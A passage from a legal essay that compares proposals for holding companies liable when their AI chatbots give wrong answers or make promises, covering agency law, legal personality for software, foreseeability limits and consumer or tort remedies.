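Under Scholz's version of the "constructive agent" idea, the company would be bound because it had authorised the program's contract or ratified (approved) it afterwards. This is attractive because agency law already explains how a company can be bound by a decision it left to someone else. Scholz also hopes that a clear link between the program's choices and the company's intent would make companies monitor their software. She fears that the American statute on electronic transactions could be read to validate every contract a program makes just because it is electronic, which might help fraudsters.

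To show that a program can be more than a tool, she cites a 1992 American decision about an algorithm that rated the safety of haulage companies. That case concerned a request for government records, so it is little help with contracts. Ratification is also an awkward explanation for an invented refund, since the airline usually rejects the promise as soon as it hears of it. Authority is a better explanation, but the airline's invitation to customers already serves the same purpose under the objective test.

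Desai and Riedl object that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that applying agency law directly is not the best way to manage them. They would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, partly through the interfaces that control which operations one program can trigger in another. For example, an airline could make its chatbot display the refund rule for a fare directly from the booking system. This would prevent many wrong answers, but a court would still need a rule for those that remained.

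Kolt doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. That is a serious problem for the company but less of one for the customer, whose claim is against the company and does not depend on whether the company could control its agent.

### Giving software legal personality

A more radical proposal is to let software own property, make contracts and be sued. The law already treats companies as persons, and the Law Commission notes that some legal systems have done the same for temples and a river. Chopra and White argue for the legal personhood of artificial agents, drawing on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", which means explaining something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. If that is the best way to predict what a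 program will do, it is less strange to say that the program knows a fact or has made a decision.

This proposal answers the objection about missing intention more directly than any other. Allen and Widdison add that people already say a chess computer plays chess, and might come to say that a trading computer makes agreements. But a customer using an airline's chatbot thinks they are dealing with the airline.

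The main weakness of giving chatbots legal personality is that a chatbot has no assets unless somebody provides them, so a customer who could sue only the chatbot would win a worthless judgment. Allen and Widdison give the example of ships, which the law treats as persons for some purposes so that people with claims can have a ship seized, but a ship is itself a valuable asset. The Law Commission lists the lack of assets as a difficulty, along with the risk that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields". It also mentions that personality could fill liability gaps and encourage innovation. It makes no recommendation, and says it is not clear that any current system is advanced enough.

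Legal personality would also require a way to identify each system. Allen and Widdison considered a public register in which a trader would name their computer and accept responsibility for it. They thought it would cost more than it was worth, because traders could get the same certainty by signing an agreement with each other. Thirty years later, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that would tie each AI system to an identified person or company, without making the system a person. Such a register could help when two AI agents make a deal and neither side knows who is behind the other. It would add little on an airline's own website, where customers can already see whose chatbot it is.

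### Enforcing only what the company could foresee

Under this proposal, a company would be bound by its chatbot's answer only if the company could reasonably have foreseen that answer. The optional article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law partly adopts this limit, but it also depends on the customer's knowledge. The argument for the limit is fairness. Allen and Widdison doubted that it was reasonable to bind a trader to a message merely because the computer could, in theory, have produced it.

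It is unclear whether the company must foresee the particular answer or only that its chatbot will sometimes get the refund rules wrong. The Law Commission, discussing negligence, remarks that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a company cannot use it as an excuse. If courts accept this, the foreseeability limit would excuse very few errors, whereas requiring the company to foresee the particular answer would excuse almost every hallucination.

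A narrow version would also reward companies for knowing less about their software. Customers would have to argue about test results they have never seen, when they can judge only whether the answer looked normal. An answer too strange for anyone to have foreseen will usually look strange to the customer too, and the objective test already protects the company in that case.

### Leaving misstatements to tort and consumer law

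The most cautious proposal is to limit contract to promises that a human has made or approved, and to treat a chatbot's false answers as misinformation. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reached a sensible result without mentioning contract formation. Compensation would generally match the customer's actual loss, which would greatly reduce the cost of a mass error. Judges would not have to extend the idea of agreement to cover a sentence that nobody intended.

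But the protection would be uneven. A British consumer might still recover the full $900 under section 50, while someone with only a negligence claim might recover nothing.

The proposal would also be hard to apply evenly to both sides. Companies want their software's sales to be binding, and Allen and Widdison saw this as the main commercial reason for enforcing such contracts. Suppose a hotel's chatbot agrees a room rate with a guest and adds that breakfast is included. If the hotel can hold the guest to the rate, it has no good reason to refuse to provide breakfast on the ground that a program wrote the message.
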